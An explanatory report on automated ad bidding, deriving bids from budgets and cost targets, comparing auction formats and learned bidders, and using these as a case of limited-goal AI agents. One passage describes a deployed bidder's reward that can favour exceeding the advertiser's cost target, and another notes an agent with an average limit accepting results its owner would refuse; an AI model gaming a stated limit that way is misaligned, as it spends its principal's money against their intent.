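# Automated ad bidding toward a cost or return target: how the limits work, how they loosen, and what they show about bounded AI agents

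## Ad auctions and the bidders that act for advertisers

Search engines and social networks sell much of their advertising space by auction. When someone types a query or opens an app, the company holds an auction among advertisers in a fraction of a second, and the winner's ad appears. Nobody could bid in each of these auctions by hand, so most advertisers use an autobidder, which is software that sets an advertiser's bid in each auction from a stated goal and stated limits. A typical instruction is to get as many sales as possible without spending more than $500 a day or more than $10 per sale on average.

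Autobidders are relevant to a debate among AI researchers about agents with limited goals. An agent that seeks as much of something as it can get, with no limit on the means, has reason to gather ever more money and influence. Some researchers therefore propose agents that aim for a set amount or stay within a fixed allowance. Others expect competition to displace such agents, because a rival without limits can outspend and outgrow them. Autobidders are limited agents already working in a competitive market, so they can help show whether limits hold, whether bidders with limits lose ground to bidders without them, and who has a reason to loosen the limits. An autobidder is a simple agent that does little besides set prices, but advertisers have used such software commercially for almost two decades.

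### From a search to a sale

Suppose someone searches Google for "leather boots". Google gathers the advertisers whose keywords match the query, and each enters a bid, the most it will pay for a click. Three shops bid $3, $2 and $1. The first shop wins and pays $2, the highest losing bid, in a second-price auction, or $3, its own bid, in a first-price auction.

The pricing rule changes how a shop should bid. Under second pricing, the bid determines whether the shop wins but not what it pays, so a shop that values a click at $3 does best to bid $3. Bidding $2.50 wouldn't lower the price if it won, and would lose the click if a rival bid $2.75. Economists call such an auction truthful. Under first pricing, a $3 bid for a $3 click leaves no gain, so the shop has to guess how low it can bid and still win ($2.01 would have been enough).

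Both rules are in use. Google switched its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by 26 Google researchers. Much of the theory still assumes a truthful auction, where the best bid is far easier to work out.

A real search auction sells several ad slots on a results page, and the lower ones attract less attention. The platform can also set a reserve price, below which it will not sell. An ad's relevance counts as well as money. The trade journalist Rijo (2026), in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, recalls the promise behind the Quality Score, which Google introduced in 2005, that a relevant ad could beat a richer rival.

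The winning shop pays its $2 only if the person clicks, and most people who click leave without buying. A conversion is the customer action an advertiser pays to obtain, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and tracking code on the shop's site reports it to the platform. If 4 clicks in 100 end in a purchase, 100 clicks at $2 cost $200 and bring four conversions, at $50 each. An autobidder works backward from the amount the advertiser will pay per conversion to a bid for each click. *Explaining Smart Bidding* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of an advertiser who will pay 50 euros per conversion. A click with a predicted 4% chance of a conversion is worth a bid of about 2 euros to that advertiser, and a click with a 1% chance is worth 50 cents.

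The advertiser chooses what counts as a conversion, and can choose something only loosely tied to sales. *What's the most popular Google Ads bid strategy?* (2025), a study by the software vendor Adalysis, advises campaigns with few conversions to count a "quality visit", such as a long enough stay on the site. An autobidder given that goal will bid for long visits, whether or not the visitors buy anything.

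### From a price per keyword to a goal with limits

Advertisers used to set bids themselves, one per keyword or group of keywords. They changed the bids by hand in their accounts, or wrote rules that raised a bid by some percentage when their ads appeared too rarely. *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, a Google guide for advertisers, says they might have time to revise only their top keywords in any one round.

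A keyword bid is also crude because it sets one price for everyone who types the phrase. Advertisers could adjust the bid by device or location, but those adjustments were still too broad. In Google's example, a mortgage lender's mobile users convert 20% less often than its other visitors, so the lender cuts every mobile bid by 20%. It then bids too little in the mornings, when people research loans on their phones before work and convert well. An autobidder sets a separate bid for each search, using the device, location, time of day, exact wording of the query and other signals.

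In place of bids, the advertiser now supplies a goal and some limits. Take an advertiser who faces four blocks of ad opportunities:

| Block | Expected conversions | Cost of the block | Cost per conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $40 | $4 |
| B | 10 | $80 | $8 |
| C | 10 | $120 | $12 |
| D | 10 | $200 | $20 |

A budget caps spending over some period, often a day. A budget of $120 buys blocks A and B, which is 20 conversions. Volume maximization means bidding for as many conversions, or as much conversion value, as the budget can buy, with no other limit on cost. Given $440, a volume-maximizing autobidder buys all four blocks and gets 40 conversions at an average of $11 each, even if the advertiser would consider that too expensive.

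An advertiser can limit that average by setting a target CPA (cost per acquisition), which is the average cost per conversion that the autobidder should hold. With a target of $10 and the same $440, the autobidder can buy A, B and C, at an average of $8, and then only part of D. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* also uses $10 as its example and warns that some conversions may cost more than the target and some less.

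A target ROAS also limits spending, but it suits advertisers whose sales differ in size. ROAS, or return on ad spend, is the value of the conversions divided by what the ads cost. In Google's *Ads Success Guide*, a target of 300% means $3 of revenue for every $1 spent. If every conversion brings in $30, a 300% target ROAS and a $10 target CPA are the same limit. The two differ for a retailer whose products range from $20 to $500, because a target ROAS lets the autobidder pay more for a customer who will probably buy the $500 item. In this report, "cost target" means either one.

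Aggarwal and colleagues write the autobidder's whole task as a short optimization problem. Let v_j be the value of winning auction j and p_j its price, and let x_j be 1 if the autobidder wins and 0 if it loses. The task is to

- maximize Σ v_j x_j
- subject to Σ p_j x_j ≤ B, the budget
- and Σ v_j x_j ≥ τ Σ p_j x_j, the cost target.

For a $10 target CPA, each conversion counts as one unit of value and τ is 1/10, so the ads must bring at least a tenth of a conversion per dollar spent. An autobidder that solves this problem is a value maximizer. Money appears only in the limits, so unspent dollars add nothing to the total it maximizes.

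Google's first product of this type was Conversion Optimizer, announced in 2007, which bid toward a maximum CPA. According to Rijo's chronology, Enhanced CPC followed in 2010 and adjusted manual bids up or down, and Target ROAS arrived in October 2013. In July 2016 Google grouped its conversion-based strategies under the name Smart Bidding. It compared the machine learning behind them to that of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords New Machine Learning Based Smart Bidding* (2016). Maximize conversions, Google's name for volume maximization, came in May 2017. In April 2021 Google made the two cost targets optional settings within its Maximize strategies, and in June 2026 it began labeling them as separate strategies again. The relabeling did not change the bidding, according to Google's *About Smart Bidding*.

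### Who runs the autobidder, and what each party wants

The autobidder usually belongs to the company that sells the ad space, though this was not always the norm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how ads are sold on ordinary websites. A publisher offers a slot through an intermediary, an exchange holds the auction, and a "demand-side platform" bids for the advertiser. Google and Meta have taken over these roles, showing ads in their own products, holding the auctions, and supplying the autobidder.

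Third parties also sell autobidders, as well as software that adjusts the targets of Google's autobidder. Some advertisers write scripts that set their bids, and Adalysis notes that Google lists those campaigns as manual.

An advertiser presumably wants profit, which is the value of what it wins minus what it pays. To maximize profit, textbook auction theory recommends working out what a conversion is worth and bidding that much. A value maximizer with a cost target does not pursue profit. Many advertisers still choose a target CPA, partly because it takes less effort and partly because many firms find it hard to put a money value on a conversion. Some may also care more about volume at an acceptable return than about profit.

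Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, offer a less obvious reason: the advertiser may not trust the seller. In their model, the platform announces a reserve price and the advertiser submits its instruction, but the platform can then change the reserve price before the auction runs.

In the four-block example, an advertiser who wants A, B and C can bid a flat $12 per conversion or set a target CPA of $8. If the platform keeps to its announced rules, with no reserve price, either instruction buys 30 conversions for $240. Suppose instead that the platform can change the reserve after seeing the instruction. Against the flat bid, it can raise the reserve to $12 and collect $360 for the same 30 conversions. Against the $8 target, a reserve of $8 brings the average cost of A and B alone to $8, so the autobidder has to drop C and the platform's revenue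 falls to $160.

In the simplest version of the model, with one advertiser, the platform's best response to a target CPA is to set no reserve price. With several advertisers, an advertiser who distrusts the platform still prefers the target, but Mehta and Perlroth could not determine what happens to revenue. If the platform can bind itself to its announced rules, the two instructions lead to the same result. Both researchers work at Google, and they note that audits and repeated dealings reduce the problem in practice. Still, the argument is relevant to bounded AI agents because here a limit makes the agent subject to it better off.

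The platform wants revenue, which usually fits well enough with what advertisers want because, as Rijo puts it, a click that sells a product pays both sides. But the limits advertisers set also restrict the platform's income. A limit binds when it changes what the bidder does. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, if every autobidder has either a binding budget or a binding cost target, the platform's revenue equals the total those limits allow it to charge for the ads it sold. The platform therefore has a standing interest in bigger budgets and looser targets, even if it never changes a bid.

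Some designs build the platform's interest into the bidding. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for testing autobidders, allows a constraint that keeps total platform revenue from falling below what a baseline strategy would have earned. A platform can also take on some of the advertiser's risk. In the scheme that *OneBid* (2026) addresses, the platform compensates advertisers for any overspending, and they typically set weak budgets or none. Because that platform loses money when its autobidder misses the target, it has its own reason to meet the target.

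Rival advertisers want the same slots at a lower price. In a second-price auction, their bids set the price the winner pays. Many of those bids also come from autobidders, often run by the same platform.

### How much advertising runs through autobidders

Neither Google nor Meta seems to publish the share of its ad revenue that comes through autobidders, so the available figures are partial. The most familiar is Google's statement in *Setting Smarter Search Bids* that more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding. This figure is based on internal data from March and April 2021 and measures the share of advertisers rather than the share of revenue.

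The best recent evidence on automated bidding's share of spending comes from the agency Tinuiti. Search Engine Land reported that Performance Max, a Google campaign type that always bids automatically, took 62% of Google Shopping spending among Tinuiti's clients in the last quarter of 2025. Automated bidding's share was at least that high, since other Shopping campaigns can also use Smart Bidding. The sample in Tinuiti's *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q4 2025* consists of advertising programs that the agency manages, which together spend over $4 billion a year, so it leans toward large advertisers.

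The figure for Meta is lower. Tinuiti's retail clients put 27% of their Meta spending into Advantage+ shopping campaigns, Meta's nearest equivalent, in the third quarter of 2025, down from 38% in the first, according to its *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q3 2025*. Meta's other campaigns can also bid automatically, so the fall does not show that advertisers returned to manual bidding.

Adalysis examined 16,825 Google search campaigns over three months of 2025. Among campaigns with conversions, excluding those that advertise on the company's own brand name, Maximize conversions was the most common bidding strategy and Target CPA came second, while manual bidding accounted for 9%. Most of the campaigns using Maximize conversions had fewer than 10 conversions a month, which Adalysis considers too few for a cost target to work. Over half of the campaigns with more than 1,000 conversions a month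 used Target CPA. These are counts of campaigns from one vendor's data, but they suggest that cost targets are most common where the autobidder has the most conversions to learn from.

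## How a target and a budget become a bid

The budget and the target apply to a whole day of spending, but an autobidder has to bid on one click at a time. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) shows how to derive each bid from these daily limits. It first assumes, unrealistically, that every auction that day and the price of winning it are known in advance. Bidding then reduces to choosing which clicks to buy at known prices.

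### The shopping problem

As before, the autobidder maximizes Σ v_j x_j, the value it wins, while keeping Σ p_j x_j, the total it pays, within the budget B. Here v_j is the expected number of conversions from winning auction j, so a click with a 4% chance of a conversion has a v_j of 0.04. Two things change. The autobidder may now buy a share of an auction, so x_j can be anything from 0 to 1. The cost target now uses T, the target CPA in dollars per conversion, which is the inverse of the required return τ. (In their survey, Aggarwal and colleagues use τ for the required return when they state the limit and for its inverse in their bid formula, which is easy to trip over.) The cost target becomes

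Σ p_j x_j ≤ T Σ v_j x_j.

The budget is a fixed limit on spending, but the limit set by the target cost per conversion, T, rises by T dollars with every conversion the autobidder wins. A conversion that costs less than T therefore leaves room for one that costs more.

Letting x_j be a fraction makes this a linear program, which standard methods can solve quickly. An advertiser can't buy part of a click, but when the auctions are many and small, the solution contains hardly any fractions.

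A target ROAS fits the same template. Here v_j is the expected sales value in dollars, and a 300% target makes T one third of a dollar of cost per dollar of sales. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) treats target CPA as a special case of target ROAS.

In the four-block example, with a $10 target and no budget limit, blocks A, B and C bring 30 conversions for $240. The target allows $300 for those, which leaves $60. Each conversion in block D costs $20, or $10 over the target, so the $60 covers the excess on six of them. The autobidder therefore buys A, B, C and 60% of D, for a total of 36 conversions at $360, or exactly $10 each.

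### From shadow prices to a bid

A real autobidder can't go through the list like this, because it has to bid before it knows the prices. Instead, it uses a shadow price for each limit, which is the number of extra conversions it could win if that limit were one dollar looser. The target's shadow price is a_T and the budget's is a_B. The derivation then takes four steps.

1. Work out what auction j uses up. It takes p_j dollars from the budget. It also takes p_j − T·v_j dollars of the room under the target, a negative number for a cheap auction, which adds room.
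2. Charge for both at their shadow prices. The net worth of auction j, in conversions, is v_j − a_B·p_j − a_T·(p_j − T·v_j).
3. Collect the terms. The net worth equals v_j(1 + T·a_T) − (a_T + a_B)p_j, and the autobidder should buy whenever this is positive, which means whenever p_j is below v_j(1 + T·a_T)/(a_T + a_B).
4. Bid exactly that threshold. In a second-price auction, the bidder wins when the price is below its bid and loses when the price is above it, so the auction does the sorting.

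The bid is therefore

b_j = v_j (1 + T·a_T) / (a_T + a_B).

The right values of a_T and a_B come from a second linear program, the dual of the first. The dual minimizes a_B·B + Σ δ_j over nonnegative a_T and a_B, where δ_j is the net worth of auction j, or zero if the net worth is negative. This minimum equals the largest number of conversions in the original problem. A slack limit has a shadow price of zero, since loosening it would add no conversions.

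The example has no budget limit, so a_B is zero. The autobidder buys only part of block D, so D's net worth must be zero; if it were positive, buying more would help. Block D has 10 conversions for $200, which gives 10(1 + 10·a_T) = 200·a_T, and a_T = 0.1. Each conversion in D costs $20 but adds $10 to the allowed spend, so it uses $10 of room, and an extra dollar of room is worth a tenth of a conversion. The bid is (1 + 10·0.1)/0.1, or $20 per expected conversion. As a check, the net worths of the four blocks are 16, 12, 8 and 0, which add up to 36.

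At $20 per expected conversion, the bid for a click with a 4% chance of a conversion is 80 cents. The $20 is twice the target. With only a cost target, the formula simplifies to T + 1/a_T per expected conversion, which is always more than T. The average cost stays at $10 because the early conversions cost much less than that.

With a budget of $120, the same advertiser gets only blocks A and B, at an average of $6 per conversion. The target is slack, so a_T is zero and the formula simplifies to v_j/a_B. The formula no longer includes T, so raising the target to $15 or cutting it to $7 would not change any bid. Any bid between $8 and $12 per expected conversion wins A and B and loses C.

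In this example, the budget binds if it is below $360, the target binds if the budget is higher, and both bind at exactly $360. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for truthful auctions under mild assumptions, only one limit binds apart from such coincidences, and the right multiplier is the smaller of the two that the limits would each require alone. This is useful to platforms because budget software is often older than cost-target software, and different teams or companies may run the two. Each system can compute its own bid, and the platform can submit the lower one. Chaining the systems, so that the budget system scales down whatever bid the target system passes on, can go badly wrong.

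The same derivation can include more limits, each with its own shadow price. If the advertiser also wants to pay at most M dollars per click on average, the bid per click becomes (v_j(1 + T·a_T) + M·a_M)/(a_T + a_M + a_B). The M·a_M term is the same for every click, so the bid is no longer proportional to the chance of a conversion.

### Why one multiplier is enough under second pricing

When the only limits are a budget and a cost target, the fraction in the bid formula is the same number for every auction, and the autobidder multiplies each v_j by it. Researchers call this uniform bidding, and *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) describes it as common in practice.

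A bidder can do no better by treating different auctions differently, because the best set of purchases always takes the cheapest conversions first. If an autobidder bought a conversion in block D for $20 while leaving one in block C at $12, swapping them would keep the count the same and free $8. *Multi-Channel Auction Design in the Autobidding World* (2023) turns this into a proof by raising the multiplier slowly from zero. Each auction the bidder begins to win is the cheapest one left per unit of value, and the bidder stops when it reaches a limit. The best set is therefore everything below some cutoff price per conversion, and a single multiplier sets that cutoff.

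The argument works only if the price does not depend on the winner's own bid. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) prove that the formula is optimal if and only if the auction is truthful. "Optimal" is slightly approximate here. With two limits, the bidder falls short of the best possible total by at most four ad impressions' worth of value and exceeds each limit by at most four impressions' worth.

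This leaves out first-price auctions and the generalized second-price auction, in which the winner of each slot on a page pays according to the next-highest bid.

### What goes wrong under first pricing

Suppose a platform sells the four blocks by first-price auction, and the highest rival bids are $4, $8, $12 and $20 per conversion. An autobidder that bids $20 in every block now pays $20 per conversion, twice the target. With a single multiplier, its best bid is $10, which wins A and B and gets 20 conversions for $200. If it could match the rival bid in each block, it would still get 36 conversions for $360.

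Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) point out in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* that an advertiser stuck with such an autobidder can split its advertising into several campaigns with different limits. Four campaigns, one per block, with targets of $4, $8, $12 and $20 and a $120 budget on the last, would recover all 36 conversions. But the advertiser would have to know which searches belong in which block.

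Uniform bidding, which multiplies every auction's value by the same number to set the bid, can fail even when rivals never change their bids. *No-Regret Algorithms in non-Truthful Auctions with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao, 2024) gives an example, scaled here to 1,000 auctions. Half the auctions are worth $1 to the bidder and half are worth 50 cents. The highest rival bid is always 50 cents, and the budget is $500. Bidding a flat 50 cents wins every auction, for $750 of value. Bidding half of each auction's value wins only the $1 auctions, for $500 of value. Bidding the full value wins both kinds but pays $1 for the better ones, so the budget runs out after about $500 of value.

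Balseiro and colleagues note one fix, in which the autobidder uses the multiplier to work out what a click is worth, then chooses the bid that a profit maximizer with that value would choose. If the click is worth 80 cents, a 50-cent bid with a 60% chance of winning has an expected gain of 18 cents. A 70-cent bid with a 90% chance has an expected gain of 9 cents, so the autobidder bids 50 cents. But it has to forecast rivals' bids to do this, which it didn't need to do under second pricing.

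Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* that even under first pricing, a single number still determines the best strategy for a bidder with a return target. That number is roughly the return on the last dollar spent. To turn it into bids, the bidder needs the distribution of rival bids and sometimes has to choose between bids at random. In their example, a bidder values an ad at 50 cents and must get at least a dollar of value per dollar spent. The highest rival bid is either zero or $1, with equal chances. Always bidding zero wins half the time and brings 25 cents of expected value at no cost, which leaves room to spend more and still meet the target. Bidding $1 a third of the time, and zero otherwise, raises the expected value to 33 cents and just meets the target.

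A real bidder has to learn the distribution as it goes, so they also measure its regret, the value it loses compared with the best strategy chosen in hindsight. If the platform reveals the highest rival bid after each auction, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of auctions. If the bidder learns only whether it won, their algorithm's regret grows with the number of auctions to the power 3/4. Over a million auctions, ignoring constants, the bidder loses about 1,000 auctions' worth of value in the first case and about 32,000 in the second. Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao had already proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the power 2/3, or about 10,000 auctions' worth, without seeing rival bids. Seeing them is therefore an advantage, and a platform that runs both the auction and the autobidder is well placed to do so.

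Deng, Mao and colleagues consider non-uniform bidding hard to do in practice, and they cite work in which uniform bidding comes close to it. The multiplier is therefore a reasonable approximation in auctions where it is not optimal, though the blocks above show that the gap can be large.

### Where the numbers come from

The large platforms do not publish their autobidding code, so outsiders rely on research papers, many by the platforms' own staff. Balseiro and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, believe their algorithms are "representative of those used by pacing services in practice". They tested the algorithms on simulated auctions modeled on 10,000 real campaigns because of confidentiality. Researchers at Chinese platforms tend to be more open about which designs they have deployed.

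The formula needs an estimate of v_j for each auction and one multiplier for all of them. A prediction model produces the estimate of v_j by estimating the chance of a click and then the chance that the click leads to a conversion. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, platforms can train these models on data from many advertisers over long periods, and the models tend to be fairly stable. The bid formula uses their predictions without correcting for errors. If the model predicts twice as many conversions as occur, the autobidder in the example spends $360 on 18 conversions instead of 36 and pays $20 for each, while its forecasts show the target being met exactly.

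The multiplier is harder to determine because it depends on the rest of the day. A burst of cheap clicks in the evening would change the best bid for the morning. *HALO* (2025), a paper on learned bidding, notes that no single best multiplier exists in real time, and says the usual response is to divide the day into steps and adjust the multiplier at each one. The starting value comes from past data, and a feedback loop corrects it based on spending and conversions so far.

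### Bidders that learn the multiplier

The feedback loop can be a simple rule, such as lowering bids when spending runs ahead of schedule, or a learned policy. *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2018) describes an early example of a learned policy. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that brought higher rewards. The program in this paper learned how to change the bid formula's parameter over the day to win the most value from a budget.

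Learning by trial and error is risky when each trial spends an advertiser's money, so many later systems learn from logs of past bidding instead. The newer "generative" bidders use the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. One common design, the Decision Transformer, predicts the next action from the sequence of situations and actions so far that day. The operator also sets a target for the total result. If that target is higher than the market can supply, the predicted bids can be poor.

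Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-free Adaptation*, add a learned profile of each advertiser to such a model. They argue that two advertisers with the same target CPA may want different bidding, and that past behavior reveals some of the difference. This bidder would act partly on preferences the advertiser never stated. So far the results come from a benchmark rather than live auctions.

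*HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer bidding system that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou has deployed. Once an hour, a large language model reviews the campaign and sets upper and lower bounds for the bids, a spending pace and a target cost per conversion. Every two minutes, a reinforcement learner picks one of five bidding programs, which include a simple feedback controller and a Decision Transformer. The chosen program then bids in each auction, so the language model never sets a bid directly. Ordinary code forces the language model's settings into fixed ranges, and if its output is still invalid after three retries, the system returns to the last valid settings. These limits apply to the bidder's parts regardless of the language model's output, and they are separate from the advertiser's target.

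The retailer JD.com has gone furthest in replacing the hand-built feedback loop. *SEGB* (2026) reports a trial of one generative bidder on 20% of the company's ad budget and traffic. It answered 99% of requests within 37.5 milliseconds, compared with 15 for the older system and a limit of 100. *TUGB* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different generative bidder now handles all of JD.com's search ads. This model starts from the same bid formula and divides each run of a campaign into 24 steps. At each step it takes in the remaining budget and time, the cost per conversion so far, the target and a few other inputs. It then outputs a single ratio that scales the bids, so the network does the job of the multiplier.

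In training, the network first learns to imitate over a million past bidding records, then practices in a simulated market built from eight separate models. It loses reward wherever the models disagree, which discourages it from exploiting the simulator's mistakes. In a seven-day test against JD.com's previous bidder, advertisers' spending, which the paper calls the "primary business metric", rose 2.3%, and the share of campaigns that met their limits also rose slightly. "Target cost", which the paper treats as a measure of order volume, rose 3.6%, though its confidence interval includes zero.

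During practice, the network never faces the cost target as a hard limit. It sees only a reward, which the paper gives as

(1 − |1 − actual CPA / target CPA|) × conversions.

This formula differs from the linear program. When the actual CPA is below the target, the number of conversions cancels out and the reward is total spending divided by the target CPA. With a $10 target, spending $120 earns a reward of 12 whether it buys 20 conversions or 12. Above the target, the reward is twice the number of conversions minus spending divided by the target. This is the same trade-off as in the derivation above, but with a_T fixed at 1/T instead of adjusted until the target holds. Extra conversions then raise the reward as long as each costs less than twice the target, even if they push the average further over it.

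In the four-block example, buying 36 conversions for $360 earns a reward of 36. Buying all of block D brings the total to 40 conversions for $440, which breaks the target by 10% but earns the same reward. If D were slightly cheaper, at $180, breaking the target would earn more than keeping to it. The penalty for uncertainty and the starting point in past behavior may keep the deployed bidder away from such cases, and violations did not appear more frequent in the live test. But an advertiser who enters a $10 target wants as many conversions as possible at an average of $10 or less, while this reward encourages the bidder to spend up to the target and, when the next conversions are cheap enough, past it.

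## Why an average target permits very expensive last conversions

An autobidder can meet a $10 average target exactly and still pay $20 for some conversions. In the four-block example, it buys 36 conversions for $360, an average of $10, but the last six, from block D, cost $20 each. That $20 is its marginal cost per conversion, meaning the cost of each of the last conversions it buys.

Blocks A, B and C together cost $60 less than the target allows. The autobidder's objective doesn't reward saving that money, so the autobidder uses it to cover the amount by which block D exceeds the target.

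Google tells advertisers that their actual cost can differ from the target because of outside factors, such as more competition, and because conversion rates can differ from its predictions. But an autobidder with perfect predictions in an unchanging market would also pay $20 in block D, because doing so gets it the most conversions. The same problem would arise for any AI agent whose limit applies to an average. Results better than the limit let the agent accept worse ones, including some its owner would have refused if asked.

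### What the last conversions do to profit

Suppose each conversion is worth $15 to the advertiser before ad costs. A bidder that maximizes profit stops after block C and earns $210. The bidder with the $10 target earns $180, because it also buys the six conversions in block D and loses $5 on each. The table compares these two bidders with bidders given other instructions.

| Instruction | Conversions | Spending | Profit |
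|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at most $15 for any conversion (profit maximizer) | 30 | $240 | $210 |
| Average of $8 | 30 | $240 | $210 |
| Average of $10 | 36 | $360 | $180 |
| Pay at most $10 for any conversion | 20 | $120 | $180 |
| Average of $15 | 40 | $440 | $160 |

A $10 limit on each conversion earns the same profit as a $10 average, with a third of the spending. The limit excludes block C, which would have been profitable, while the average target includes part of D. Advertisers can approximate a limit on each conversion with a bid cap, but bid caps usually apply to clicks. A cap of 60 cents per click allows $15 per conversion if 4% of clicks convert, and $30 if only 2% do.

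Setting the target at $15, the full value of a conversion, gives the worst result. In a larger market, the autobidder would keep buying until its average cost reached $15, and the advertiser would make no profit.

The loss from the $10 target depends on how steeply prices rise. If conversions in block D cost $16 each, the spare $60 covers the excess over $10 on all ten, and the bidder earns $10 less than the profit maximizer. If they cost $40 each, it covers the excess on only two, but the bidder earns $50 less. The loss stays below $60 however expensive D becomes.

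Real auctions offer conversions at many more than four prices. Mehta and Perlroth use an example in which the number of conversions available at or below a price p grows in proportion to pⁿ. The average cost is then n/(n+1) times the highest price paid, so a bidder with a target of T buys everything up to T(1 + 1/n). A small n means that prices rise steeply as the bidder buys more. With a $10 target and conversions worth $15, the results are:

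| n | Conversions available if the price doubles | Highest price paid | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4 times as many | $30.00 | 29% |
| 1 | 2 times as many | $20.00 | 11% |
| 2 | 4 times as many | $15.00 | none |
| 4 | 16 times as many | $12.50 | 20% |

In the last row the target is too strict, because the bidder stops at $12.50 and misses the conversions that cost between $12.50 and $15. The same $10 target can be too loose, too strict or exactly right, depending on prices that the advertiser doesn't see.

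Competition is one reason the price of additional ads can rise steeply. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, describe two advertisers who compete for identical ads and split them in proportion to their budgets. If one has a budget of $1, the other needs $9 to win 90% of the ads and $99 to win 99%. The first 90% costs 10 cents per percentage point, and the next nine points cost $10 each.

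Their model uses first-price auctions, in which a maximum bid and an average return target set the same limit. No single conversion costs more than the target, but the marginal cost can still be high. Suppose the platform sells the four blocks by first-price auction and the advertiser bids the same amount on each. Raising the bid from $8 to $12 adds block C, but it also raises the price of A and B. Spending goes from $160 to $360, so the ten extra conversions cost $20 each, although the advertiser's report shows $12 for every conversion.

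### Estimating the cost of the last conversions

An advertiser can estimate marginal cost by comparing results at two targets and dividing the extra spending by the extra conversions. In the four-block example, an $8 target yields 30 conversions for $240 and a $10 target yields 36 for $360, so the extra six cost $120, or $20 each.

Google's *Estimate your results with bid, budget, and target simulators* describes tools that let an advertiser test different settings without changing the live target. They use the previous seven days of auctions to estimate what the ads would have cost and how many conversions they would have brought under each setting. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google AdWords Automated Bidding Tools* gives the example of a campaign with a $9 target and about 740 conversions a week. The simulator estimates that a target of $11.30 would bring about 280 more.

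If the campaign meets both targets exactly, the calculation is:

- At $9, 740 conversions cost $6,660.
- At $11.30, 1,020 conversions cost $11,526.
- The extra 280 conversions cost $4,866, or about $17.38 each.

For an advertiser who earns $15 per conversion, moving to the higher target would cut weekly profit from $4,440 to $3,774, even though the average cost per conversion would be only $11.30. The extra 280 conversions would cost an average of $17.38 each, and the last of them would probably cost more than that.

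The simulator doesn't do this subtraction for profit. Meijer points out in *Bid strategy profit simulator*, a help page from the software vendor TrueClicks, that Google usually doesn't have the advertiser's profit margins. For a campaign with a history of conversions, Google bases its recommended target on the average cost per conversion over the past 30 days, adjusted for conversions that arrive late, and not on marginal cost. An advertiser who had been buying all four blocks would get a recommended target of $11, although the most profitable target is $8.

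Simulators may also be unavailable if a campaign has few clicks, recently ran an experiment, or came close to its daily budget at least once in the past week. Google shows suggested budgets instead of the campaign simulator for campaigns it labels "Limited by budget". The simulators' estimates come from past auctions, so they presumably leave out how rival autobidders would respond to higher bids.

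The alternative is to actually run both targets, but this takes a lot of conversions. Suppose the advertiser in Search Engine Roundtable's example ran each target for a week and got exactly the simulated results. If customers convert independently of one another, chance alone makes the difference of 280 conversions uncertain by about 84 either way. The marginal cost could then be from $13 to $25, even if demand was the same in both weeks. In a campaign with 30 conversions at one target and 36 at the other, the difference of six is uncertain by about 16, so the comparison is useless. Google's advice to judge a campaign on at least 30 conversions may be adequate for estimating a rough average, but not the marginal cost.

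Marginal figures are most useful for moving money between campaigns. Suppose two campaigns both average $10 per conversion, but the last conversions cost $20 each in the first and $12.50 each in the second. Moving $100 from the first to the second loses five conversions and gains eight. Search Engine Land's *5 Steps To Leverage Those AdWords Bid Simulations For Maximum Return* ranks keywords by the extra return from raising their bids by 50%. One keyword ranked second on that measure but fifth on average return.

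Public measurements of the typical gap between average and marginal cost seem to be scarce. The 280 extra conversions above come from a single product example. A good estimate would require a platform or large agency to randomly assign different targets across many campaigns, then publish the spending and conversions at each target. Even then, the counts would include some conversions that tracking software credits to ads but that would have happened anyway. If a fifth of the 280 would have happened without the extra spending, each of the remaining 224 cost about $21.70.

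### Why an advertiser who wants profit might accept an average

An average target is easy to set and easy to check. Suppose the owner of a firm tells its marketing department to win as many customers as it can at an average of $10 each. At the end of the month, the owner can check the average from total spending and the number of new customers. To check a limit on the cost of the last customer, the owner would have to know how many customers the department would have won at a different level of spending. Managers often set departments simple goals of this kind, and a target CPA gives the same goal to software. But if the department's bonus depends on volume and average cost, it has the same incentive as the autobidder to use what it saved on cheap customers to win expensive ones.

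This argument explains why an advertiser would choose an average, but not why it would choose $10 rather than $8. The advertiser needs information about marginal cost to find the $8 target, which is best only while prices stay the same. If block A's price doubles to $8 per conversion, the bidder can no longer buy block C without pushing the average above $8. It drops C, although C is still worth buying, and earns $140. A bidder with a $15 limit on each conversion keeps C and earns $170.

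Feng and colleagues find that a market can still work fairly well when advertisers have complicated preferences but can give an autobidder only a budget and a maximum bid. If no advertiser can gain by changing its instructions, the resulting allocation is worth at least half as much as the best possible one, measured by what advertisers would be willing to pay. This guarantee depends on advertisers being able to set budgets. If they can set only a maximum bid or a return target, the best allocation can be worth many times as much as the actual one, and the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

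Mehta and Perlroth's argument about distrust of the platform applies even when the advertiser knows exactly what a conversion is worth. An advertiser who expects the platform to raise its reserve price to match a flat bid effectively faces a first-price auction, so it bids less than the $15 a conversion is worth. In the four-block example, its best flat bid is $8, which buys A and B for $160 and earns $140. A flat bid of $12 would earn $90.

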